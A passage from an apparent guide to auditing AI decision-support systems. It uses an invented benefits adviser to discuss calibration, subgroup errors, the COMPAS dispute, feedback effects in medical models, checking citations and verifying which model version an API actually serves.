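A simple randomising method avoids this. The forecaster uses only round figures (0%, 10%, 20% and so on) and records how often it rained after each. Suppose it has rained on more than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast, and on fewer than 50% of the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster then picks between 40% and 50% at random. Rain would worsen the record at 40% but improve it at 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. With suitable odds, these effects roughly cancel on average, so the gaps between the forecasts and the actual frequency of rain shrink over time. The forecaster can always find such a pair of neighbouring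 figures, or one figure that is already accurate, because a forecast of 0% is never too high and a forecast of 100% is never too low. The method works as long as the weather does not depend on the random choice.

Economists and statisticians then asked which other tests an ignorant forecaster could pass. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, surveys results in which someone who knows the test but nothing about the data can pass it. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, call such tests, including calibration tests, manipulable. They also construct a test that a real expert will probably pass but an ignorant forecaster cannot rely on passing.

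Feinberg and Stewart's (2008) cross-calibration test checks whether each of several forecasters is calibrated given what the others predicted. A real expert is guaranteed to pass, while a false one fails except in a set of situations that is small in a technical sense.

These theorems don't make an ordinary audit pointless. Foster and Vohra's result concerns a long series of forecasts, and the method above requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast. It wouldn't work in the invented audit, where the specialists establish the correct answers only after the adviser has made all its recommendations. An operator who wanted to cheat would find it much easier to state the average every time. A pass is also still accurate, since the ignorant forecaster's figures do match the outcomes, but it isn't evidence of knowledge. However, proof that a nonmanipulable test exists doesn't establish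 how many cases an auditor would need.

Cross-calibration is the easiest of these ideas to use. The auditor could build a crude comparison model that uses only income and savings. Suppose the benefits adviser gives each of 100 applicants a 50% chance of being eligible, while the crude model gives 50 of them a 90% chance and the other 50 a 10% chance. If 45 of the first 50 and 5 of the others are eligible, the adviser's figure is right on average but badly wrong for both halves, because it did not use the information in applicants' income and savings.

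### Averages that hide groups

The same problem can affect particular kinds of people. Suppose the auditor checks 400 recommendations at 90% confidence and finds these results:

| Applicants | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees with regular wages | 320 | 300 | 94% |
| Self-employed people | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| All | 400 | 360 | 90% |

The office's claim is true overall. But a caseworker who sees "90%" beside a self-employed applicant's name faces a one-in-four chance of error, and one who handles only such applicants faces it whenever the system shows 90%. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the 95% Wilson interval for the self-employed group runs from about 65% to 83%, entirely below the agreed minimum of 87%.

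To find such errors, the auditor needs separate results for each group and enough cases in each. A group that makes up 2% of applicants would supply only about eight cases in a random sample of 400, so the auditor should draw extra cases from small groups and weight the results when calculating the overall figure. The auditor should also name the groups in advance, because if there are enough groups, some will look miscalibrated by chance. The auditor should also check for groups in which the adviser is right more often than its stated confidence implies, since an operator could deliberately lower the adviser's stated confidence to trigger abstentions.

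### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It scores each person from 1 to 10 and labels the score low, medium or high risk. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* found that 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of women with the same rating. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

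The results for race caused a much longer argument. ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk":

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| False positive rate: share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
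| False negative rate: share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" this conclusion. The company argued that black and white defendants with higher-risk ratings reoffended at similar rates, 63% and 59% in ProPublica's own figures, and that ProPublica had not accounted for the difference in the two groups' overall reoffending rates.

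Both sides had the numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS was approximately calibrated within each race, and showed why its error rates still had to differ. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of those rated higher risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. In a group of *N* people, COMPAS correctly rates *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) as higher risk. For each of them, it wrongly rates (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV others. Dividing these errors by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who do not reoffend gives:

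FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV but different reoffending rates *p*, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Suppose PPV is 60% and FNR is 35% in both groups. With reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, their FPRs would be 45% and 28%. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) reaches a similar result for scores that are not split into "low" and "higher". The only exceptions are when the groups have equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

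Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replies that the gap in false positive rates grew to three to one when ProPublica counted only high scores, and Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a higher cut-off. ProPublica's argument from likelihood ratios is less convincing. These ratios measure how much a higher-risk rating raises the odds of reoffending, and they were 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for black ones. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black one, but its own table shows the opposite, because black defendants had a higher overall rate of reoffending. Northpointe's parity is also only approximate. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) recalculated the shares with slightly different methods and got 68.1% for black defendants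 and 66.1% for white ones.

An operator can equalise some error rates by setting a different threshold for each group, but people with the same risk may then get different ratings. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) equalises false positive rates in a worked example with base rates of 50% and 30% by lowering the second group's threshold to a risk of 30%. According to the book, equal false positive rates are most important for detention, since a false positive there means holding someone who would not have offended. It also describes calibration as essential for a doctor who applies a single threshold to every patient. This seems right, and it means Northpointe's evidence of parity could not settle whether courts should use COMPAS to detain people.

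All these figures also treat arrests as crimes. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) point out that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 90% of the reoffenders in one group but 60% in the other. The arrest rates would be 36% and 24%, and a score calibrated to arrests would give the groups different risks even though they reoffend at the same rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the loss of public safety that critics of fairness rules attribute to equal error rates depends on measuring accuracy against biased arrest data.

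An auditor of such a system should therefore publish the number of false positives and false negatives for each group, how often the outcome occurred in each group, and exactly what counted as the outcome. For the benefits adviser, that would include how many eligible applicants in each group it marked as ineligible.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some outcomes are missing because of the decisions the system informed. Suppose the invented office reviews the people it pays but never reopens a rejection. The system makes 1,000 recommendations at 90% confidence. Of these, 600 are "eligible", and reviews confirm 570 of them, or 95%. If only 300 of the 400 "not eligible" recommendations are right, the system is right in 87% of all 1,000 cases, but the office would not know this from its reviews.

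An auditor who knows only the 570 confirmed cases can still calculate limits on the adviser's accuracy, which ranges from 57% if every rejection was wrong to 97% if every rejection was right. Having specialists decide a random sample of the rejected applications would narrow this range considerably, and the files already contain the information they need.

Specialists cannot do this when the correct answer is a future event. A lender doesn't normally learn whether the people it turned down would have repaid, but it could find out by lending to a small random share of them and accepting some bad debts. The auditor would then compare their repayments with the system's predictions.

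Randomly releasing defendants would be much harder to justify. Broward County mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial, and people in jail have little opportunity to commit the offences that COMPAS predicts. In one analysis, ProPublica excluded the time defendants spent in custody. This corrects for the lost time, but the people judges release may still differ from those they detain.

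Unequal follow-up can also distort the results. An analyst can count someone as a reoffender after three months but needs two full years of records to count someone as a non-reoffender. If the analyst keeps recent reoffenders and drops everyone else without two years of records, the reoffending rate will be too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the two-year files that ProPublica built, so the overall rates in the table above are less certain than the counts make them look. Chouldechova's equation still applies if the true rates differ.

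### Advice that changes the outcome

Even with complete records, a correct forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of a heart attack, and this is their true risk without treatment. Doctors treat them all, which halves the risk. About 20 have heart attacks instead of 40, so an auditor who compared the forecast with the outcomes would call the model badly overconfident.

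The opposite case is more dangerous, because harmful advice can make a model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer and uses a model to choose those likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients needed it most.

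Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the hospital used to treat everyone:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with everyone treated | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After, with only slow-growing tumours treated | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model ranks patients more accurately. A calibration test would at first show a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% survived. But if the hospital then changed the model's figure to 30%, the model would pass its next calibration test and the harm would continue.

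Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can stay calibrated after its introduction only if, for every kind of patient, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. The proof assumes that the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these assumptions, a hospital should expect a useful model's calibration to change.

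A fall in AUC can likewise be a good sign. The paper's 2023 preprint suggests that a widely used sepsis model may have scored poorly because staff treated the patients it flagged, which would make the remaining cases harder to predict. The model may instead have worked badly at a new hospital. The AUC alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

A prediction can also prevent doctors from learning that it was wrong. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that gives stem-cell transplant patients less than a 10% chance of survival and therefore excludes them from ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood. If ECMO later improved enough to save these patients, the hospital would not find out, because it would have treated none of them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* extends the point to patients who would have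 died even with treatment. Once doctors withhold treatment, a patient's death does not show whether treatment would have failed.

An auditor cannot interpret any of these results without knowing who received treatment and whether the doctor had seen the prediction. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests separating out cases that doctors decided without an AI prediction, or in which they treated the patient despite a predicted poor outcome. These cases are useful but may be unusual, since doctors who ignored a prediction probably had a reason. A hospital could instead run the model for some months and record its predictions without showing them to anyone. That would test whether the predictions are accurate under existing care, but not whether using them helps patients.

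To measure a model's effect on patients, the preprint recommends a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors but not others and compares their patients' outcomes. It describes simple before-and-after comparisons as weaker, because other policies or general trends may have changed the outcomes in the meantime.

This problem mostly doesn't affect the invented benefits adviser, because an applicant's eligibility does not depend on what the adviser recommends. The adviser can therefore stay calibrated and still be useful. That would change if the office also used it to predict overpayments. Staff would check the riskiest cases and correct many before any overpayment occurred, so the predictions would look too pessimistic. The auditor would need a record of every check, and ideally a small random group of cases that staff had handled without seeing the prediction.

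## Checking whether the cited sources support the recommendation

An adviser can be right 90% of the time and still cite the wrong rules. In the invented benefits office, this would matter most to applicants who appeal, because they have to respond to the rule the office cites. Few users would catch the mistake themselves. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a survey in 27 markets in which 4% of people said they always or often click through from AI chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines.

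An auditor who does check the citations has four separate questions to answer:

- Does the source exist?
- Does it say what the adviser claims?
- Did it influence the recommendation?
- Did the adviser leave out contrary or better sources?

If a cited source is public, an outsider can read it to check whether it exists and supports the recommendation. It is almost impossible to judge from outside whether the source influenced the recommendation, because an adviser can produce the same text whether it used a rule or merely attached it. An outsider who knows benefits law may notice that a rule is missing, but only the operator's records can show whether the adviser failed to find it or found it and dropped it.

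### Reviewing a sample of citations

To measure support, the auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of recommendations and save a copy of each cited source.
2. Split each recommendation into statements that could be true or false on their own.
3. Match each statement to its citation, and list the statements that have none.
4. Ask two reviewers whether each source supports its statement, without showing them the adviser's confidence or each other's answers.
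5. Measure how often the reviewers agree, and have a third settle the rest.

Saving a copy of each answer matters because the auditor may not be able to reproduce it. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a test of references in neurocritical care, notes that the same prompt can produce different references each time.

Splitting a recommendation into separate claims matters because one sentence can need several sources. "Savings of 14,000 are below the limit of 16,000" contains a fact from the applicant's file and a fact from the rules. Some systems already present their advice as separate claims with links to sources. This can lead people to trust the advice more, which does harm if the links are wrong. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians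 placed substantially more trust in recommendations split into separate claims with links to guidelines.

Suppose two reviewers check 300 of the invented adviser's citations. Both find support in 245 cases and both find none in 35. They disagree on the other 20, with each reviewer finding support in ten that the other rejects. The third reviewer finds support in ten of the 20, so the final count is 255 supported citations out of 300, or 85%.

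The reviewers agreed in 280 cases, or 93%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because each of them marked 85% of the citations as supported, and two people who did so at random would agree 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5%, of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

κ = (0.933 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745) = 0.74

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, so 0.74 is respectable. If it were 0.3, the reviewers would probably be using different definitions of "support", and the auditor should clarify the definition and start again with new cases.

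The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 300), or about four percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 81% and 89%. That is well below the 98% that the invented office agreed to.

When recommendations carry several citations, the share with full support can be lower than the 85% of citations that support their claims. If each recommendation has four citations and failures are independent, the share is 0.85⁴, or about 52%. But failures may not be independent. The share would be 85% if they always occurred together, and 40% if no recommendation had more than one. The auditor should therefore count fully supported recommendations directly. Clustered failures also make the estimate for citations less precise. If the 300 citations came from 75 recommendations and those in each recommendation always failed together, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points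 instead of four.

### SourceCheckup

Human reviewers are expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SourceCheckup, a system for checking the sources cited in medical answers. GPT-4 wrote one question from each of 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, UpToDate's articles for doctors and a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five systems answered the questions in January 2024: GPT-4 with and without web search, Claude 2.1, Mistral Medium and Gemini Pro. GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every source in the same answer, for a total of more than 40,000 pairs.

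Only 40% to 70% of a model's links worked when it had no web search. A broken link may once have been real, so Wu and colleagues looked for archived copies of the missing pages. They found copies for at most 6.5% of any model's broken links, which suggests that the models invented most of the others. GPT-4 with web search did not invent links, but its sources did not support about 30% of its statements. Nearly half of its answers had at least one unsupported statement. Across all five systems, about 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support.

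These results suggest that unsupported statements cluster in some answers. A doctor who checked how the answers were split into statements counted 330 statements in answers to 72 questions, or about 4.6 per answer. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, only about 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but more than half of the answers from GPT-4 with web search were. Differences in answer length could explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

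The automated judge also made mistakes. Three doctors reviewed 284 pairs, and GPT-4's verdicts matched their majority view 88% of the time. That was higher than the doctors' average agreement with each other, but a 12% error rate can still make the measured rate too low, as the specialists' mistakes did in the calibration test. If the judge made errors at that rate in both directions, the invented adviser's citations would get a measured rate of 77%, although 85% are sound. An auditor can correct for this by having people review a random subset and measuring how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects a citation. The errors accumulate when the auditor scores whole answers. A judge that wrongly rejected 12% of supported statements would pass only about 53% of flawless five-statement answers, so SourceCheckup may have overstated how many answers lacked full support. However, it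 accepted a statement if any source in the answer supported it, which is more lenient than checking the attached citation.

GPT-4 was also judging its own answers, and a model may rate its own answers too highly, so the researchers had it judge 100 pairs from Claude as well. The study later appeared in *Nature Communications* as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). All five systems are now far out of date, so the method is more useful to an auditor than the percentages.

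### News assistants and newer chatbots

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written each one.

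They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of the answers. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. These figures include answers with no source, so they are not directly comparable with SourceCheckup's. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained of "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but do not support the text. When asked about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but did not refer to six of them, including a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak.

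The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and EBU/BBC suggest that Gemini may have responded by writing phrases such as "according to CBC News" without a matching link. The journalists also worked for the organisations whose reporting the answers were meant to use. Project teams rechecked every significant problem the journalists recorded, which would remove false alarms but was less likely to find problems the journalists had missed. An auditor who copied this design should have two people independently rate some of the same answers. The EBU/BBC toolkit accompanying the study has useful labels for these reviewers, including ones for invented links and false claims that a source is unavailable.

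The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). More recent evidence comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, which put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found many accurate answers but inconsistent attribution to sources. Some chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact scored answers on five broad criteria, including accuracy and consistency, so its test did not repeat SourceCheckup's.

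Its examples are still useful for auditing a benefits adviser. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the test, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Several gave a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, although a rate of £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. A chatbot could cite a real but outdated government page for the lower figure, and a reviewer who checked only that the page existed and supported the figure would pass it. For this reason, *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats whether a source is adequate for the user's situation as a separate question. The terms the invented office agreed to already cover this, because they require each cited rule to have been in force.

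Gemini also made an error that reviewers could not have found by checking any one source. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, it subtracted 2,316 arrivals in July from a total of 14,526 up to 1 August. The answer, 12,210, wrongly included arrivals on 1 August. Reviewers should mark such a statement as a calculation and check both the figures and the working.

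### Correct citations added afterwards

A citation can pass all of these checks even if the model did not use the source to produce its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The model writes the answer, then finds and cites a document that supports it. The paper calls this post-rationalisation, and calls a citation faithful only if the answer causally depends on the cited document. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) warns that people commonly assume this dependence without verifying it.

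The distinction matters when a rule really changes. If the savings limit fell to 12,000, an adviser that relied on its training could keep approving applicants with 14,000 in savings while citing the new rule. Before the change, its citations would all have looked correct.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) measured unfaithful citations on four sets of questions. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. The paper also compared a general model with three search agents, which had been further trained from that model with rewards for answers that a program could verify as correct. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, and one agent's were slightly worse, so an operator cannot offer high accuracy as evidence that its citations are faithful. The one-in-seven figure may not apply to the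 benefits adviser, since a model is more likely to have learned Wikipedia's contents in training than an office's internal guidance.

### Removing or altering a source

The invented office's terms already require the advice to change when the auditor changes the cited rule in a test copy, but a single changed run is hard to interpret. The adviser, like many systems that cite sources, might use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The auditor should therefore run the same application under several conditions:

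- with nothing changed, to see how much the advice varies by chance;
- without the cited rule;
- with the cited rule altered so that the correct advice would be different;
- without some irrelevant passage, to see whether any change to the prompt affects the advice.

Suppose an AI adviser changes its recommendation in 5 of 100 cases when the auditor reruns them unchanged, and in 70 of 100 when the auditor alters the cited rule. Chance could account for a few of the 70, so the rule probably influenced the advice in somewhat more than 65 cases. Without the unchanged runs, the auditor could not tell the rule's influence from ordinary variation.

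A rule may have affected the recommendation even if removing it makes no difference. A guidance note might repeat the same savings limit, so the adviser could use either document and the auditor would have to remove both. The model might also have used the rule when it was there, then relied on its training once the rule was gone. Altering the rule avoids this problem, but the model may ignore a limit that conflicts with everything else in the prompt.

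The choice of case matters too. An applicant with 2,000 in savings would qualify under a limit of either 16,000 or 12,000, so lowering the limit would not show whether the source influenced the advice. Even a well-chosen case shows only that the source had an influence, not that the adviser interpreted it correctly or that nothing else affected the outcome.

### VERDICT

A system could instead derive its decisions from recorded rules, so that the stated reasons are the actual ones. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents such a system, VERDICT, which decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into logical conditions and extracts the relevant facts from the patient's record. It marks each fact as observed, filled in under a stated policy, or unknown. A solver, a program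 that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, then makes the decision. The system also calculates the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision.

In the invented benefits office, a similar system might record savings of 14,000 as observed and "no partner" as an assumption the office makes when the form is blank. The caseworker could see the assumption and correct it.

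The researchers also tested ordinary systems, in which a language model makes the decision. They took patients whom a system had rejected and edited their records so that the system's stated reasons no longer applied. The systems changed their decisions in only 26.6% to 65.0% of cases. A clinician who checked a sample of the edits found about 80% of them valid, so the best system's true rate could have been as high as about 81%. Even at that rate, many of the stated reasons did not determine the decision. The researchers tested only rejections, so the results do not show whether the reasons for accepting patients were any better.

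VERDICT's reasons always determine its decisions, but this guarantee covers only the translated rules and records. If the language model misread savings of 14,000 as 1,400, the solver would reason correctly from the wrong figure. In one test, VERDICT disagreed with the reference answers in 59 of 363 cases. Ten of these disagreements came from misreading the text and 31 from handling missing information differently. All the patient records were synthetic, and real records are messier.

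VERDICT was still at least as accurate as the ordinary systems. With GPT-4.1, it matched 90.2% of the reference answers on 552 cases, compared with 87.9% for the best alternative. That makes the design attractive for benefits decisions, which also apply written rules to a file. An auditor could check the translation of each rule once, since it would apply to every applicant, and then sample applicants' files for misread facts.

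### Missing sources and retrieval records

Leaving out a source can make advice wrong even when every citation is accurate. Suppose an AI adviser rejects an applicant with 20,000 in savings and correctly cites the 16,000 savings limit. If 8,000 of the savings is compensation for an injury, and another rule exempts such payments, only 12,000 counts and the applicant is eligible.

The auditor can find omissions by asking specialists to list the rules relevant to each case before they see the adviser's citations. In the report, the auditor should separate missing rules that would have changed the advice from those that would only have added detail. AI assistants have made similar omissions when answering questions about the news. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy, none of which mentioned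 the constitutional changes that had let him stay in office. ChatGPT and Perplexity also told the German broadcaster ZDF that ZDF had no information on subjects it had covered.

The specialists' list shows that a rule is missing, and the operator's retrieval records can show why. The auditor should request these for each sampled case, along with the model version:

| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to establish |
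|---|---|---|
| Documents retrieved | The exact passages that the search found and those that reached the model | Whether the model received the cited rule |
| Ranking | The order, the scores and the cut-off | Whether a better source narrowly missed selection |
| Dates | When each document took effect, when the office last updated it and when the search ran | Whether the adviser used the rule in force |
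| Exclusions | Blocked sources, filters, and passages dropped to save space | Whether the office's settings hid a contrary source |
| Paid placement | Payments or agreements that affect which sources appear, and any resulting change in rank | Whether someone paid for a source's prominence |

In the compensation example, the exemption might have ranked sixth when only five passages reached the model, which the office could fix by raising the cut-off. If the exemption did reach the model, the fault lies in how the model used it. The records are good evidence that a passage didn't influence the advice if it never reached the model, but much weaker evidence that a passage did, since the model may not have used everything it received. These conclusions depend on the records being complete and unaltered.

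Sources can be missing from an answer for legal or commercial reasons that users never see. Many of the broadcasters in the EBU/BBC study normally try to block AI assistants from their websites, but lifted the blocks for the test. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources ChatGPT cited came from Wikipedia. The reason is not known, but the study suggests that it may be a copyright lawsuit by Canadian media organisations against OpenAI.

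Public agencies could make retrieval records part of the official file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that American agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in an administrative action, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Adding the retrieval settings would let a court or an auditor see which sources the system could have used.

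Paid placement is unlikely in a benefits office, but a commercial AI adviser on loans or medicines might rank a sponsor's material above independent guidance. The auditor could run the same questions with the paid ranking on and off, then compare the sources and the advice. If the advice changed, the auditor should report the number of affected cases and name the sponsor, even if every sponsored citation was accurate.

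## Establishing which model, version and data lie behind the recommendation

A test result applies only to the system that answered the test cases. Suppose the invented benefits adviser is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, but at busy hours the developer sends 30% of requests to a smaller model that is right only 75% of the time at that confidence. During those hours, the adviser is right 85.5% of the time. An auditor who entered test applications on a quiet evening would still measure 90%. A sample from the logs would include the smaller model's answers, but not those of a model the developer introduced a month later.

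The office may know nothing about the smaller model. The office sends text to an endpoint, the network address of the developer's service, and receives text back. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note that providers typically offer endpoints for a fixed version, but that customers have no practical way to check that the version stays the same.

### How the model behind an endpoint changes

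Providers can update a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its safety policies or the software that runs it without changing the endpoint. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran exactly as the model returned it fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Part of the fall could be due to new formatting that stopped otherwise good code from running, but customers' software that ran the code automatically would still have failed more often.

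Such changes seem fairly common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They found 36 likely changes at six of the providers, slightly more than one per endpoint per year. Some changes surprise even the company responsible. In three incidents in 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

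A provider can also save money by substituting a cheaper model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that researchers have already observed undisclosed substitutions at commercial gateways, which resell access to many developers' models. They cite *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), which audited ten gateways and found that their documentation, pricing pages and policy statements did not explicitly disclose the practices it describes.

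Compression is a milder form of substitution, and some companies disclose it. In 2024, for example, Together.ai stated that it served compressed versions of Meta's Llama models. Customers should still want to know about compression, because Singh found that the number of answers it switched between right and wrong was typically about five times what the net change in accuracy suggested.

Sometimes a fault affects only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes faults at Anthropic in 2025, including routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic took weeks to detect them. A provider may also openly route requests to a different model. According to Lu and colleagues, DeepSeek announced in its release notice that requests for "deepseek-v4-flash"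 temporarily go to the newer V4.1-Flash, so a log that recorded only the requested name would misidentify the model that answered.

### A black-box identity test

An auditor can test a model's identity without seeing inside the service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a question about two sets of outputs, and answer it as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts. One of their sets has 25 prompts that ask for the continuation of a Wikipedia passage.
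2. Run a trusted copy of the claimed model and collect about ten answers to each prompt.
3. Send the same prompts to the service, with the same settings, and collect as many answers again.
4. Compare answers to the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character.
5. Calculate the distance between the two sets.
6. Test whether chance could explain a distance that large.

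The distance is:

average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose that, on average, two reference answers match at 40% of positions, two of the service's answers match at 46%, and a reference answer matches one of the service's answers at 35%. The distance is 0.40 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.35, or 0.16. If the same model had produced both sets, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

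To test whether chance could explain the distance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two sets, recalculate the distance and repeat this many times. If only 4 of 999 random splits give a distance at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is (4 + 1) ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. At the 1% significance level, the auditor would conclude that the service's outputs differ from the reference model's.

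In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) 77.4% of the time. It detected every swap between models from different families but missed some swaps within the Llama family. It distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-parameter version only 75% of the time. This weakness matters because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to cut costs unnoticed.

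Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run genuine copies for comparison. They accepted a service if it matched either the full-precision model or a common half-precision version. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity's failed every test, while Together.ai's passed every test despite the disclosed compression. Liang co-founded Together AI, though the researchers say no provider saw the results before publication.

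A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not why. The answers from Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but Perplexity's answers also looked unusually repetitive, which could result from a different randomness setting. A failed test also doesn't prove that the service is worse. On a set of programming problems, the distance between two services' outputs was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

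Other identity tests need a reference too. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a single answer from the service for each prompt and ranks it among about 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the service's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The test requires the local model's token probabilities, so an auditor could not use it for a model whose weights the developer keeps secret.

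### Checking for changes between audits

An auditor who only wants to know whether anything has changed has cheaper options than running the full identity test every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the method compares averages over several requests. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly sampling would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The main drawback is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, supply token probabilities.

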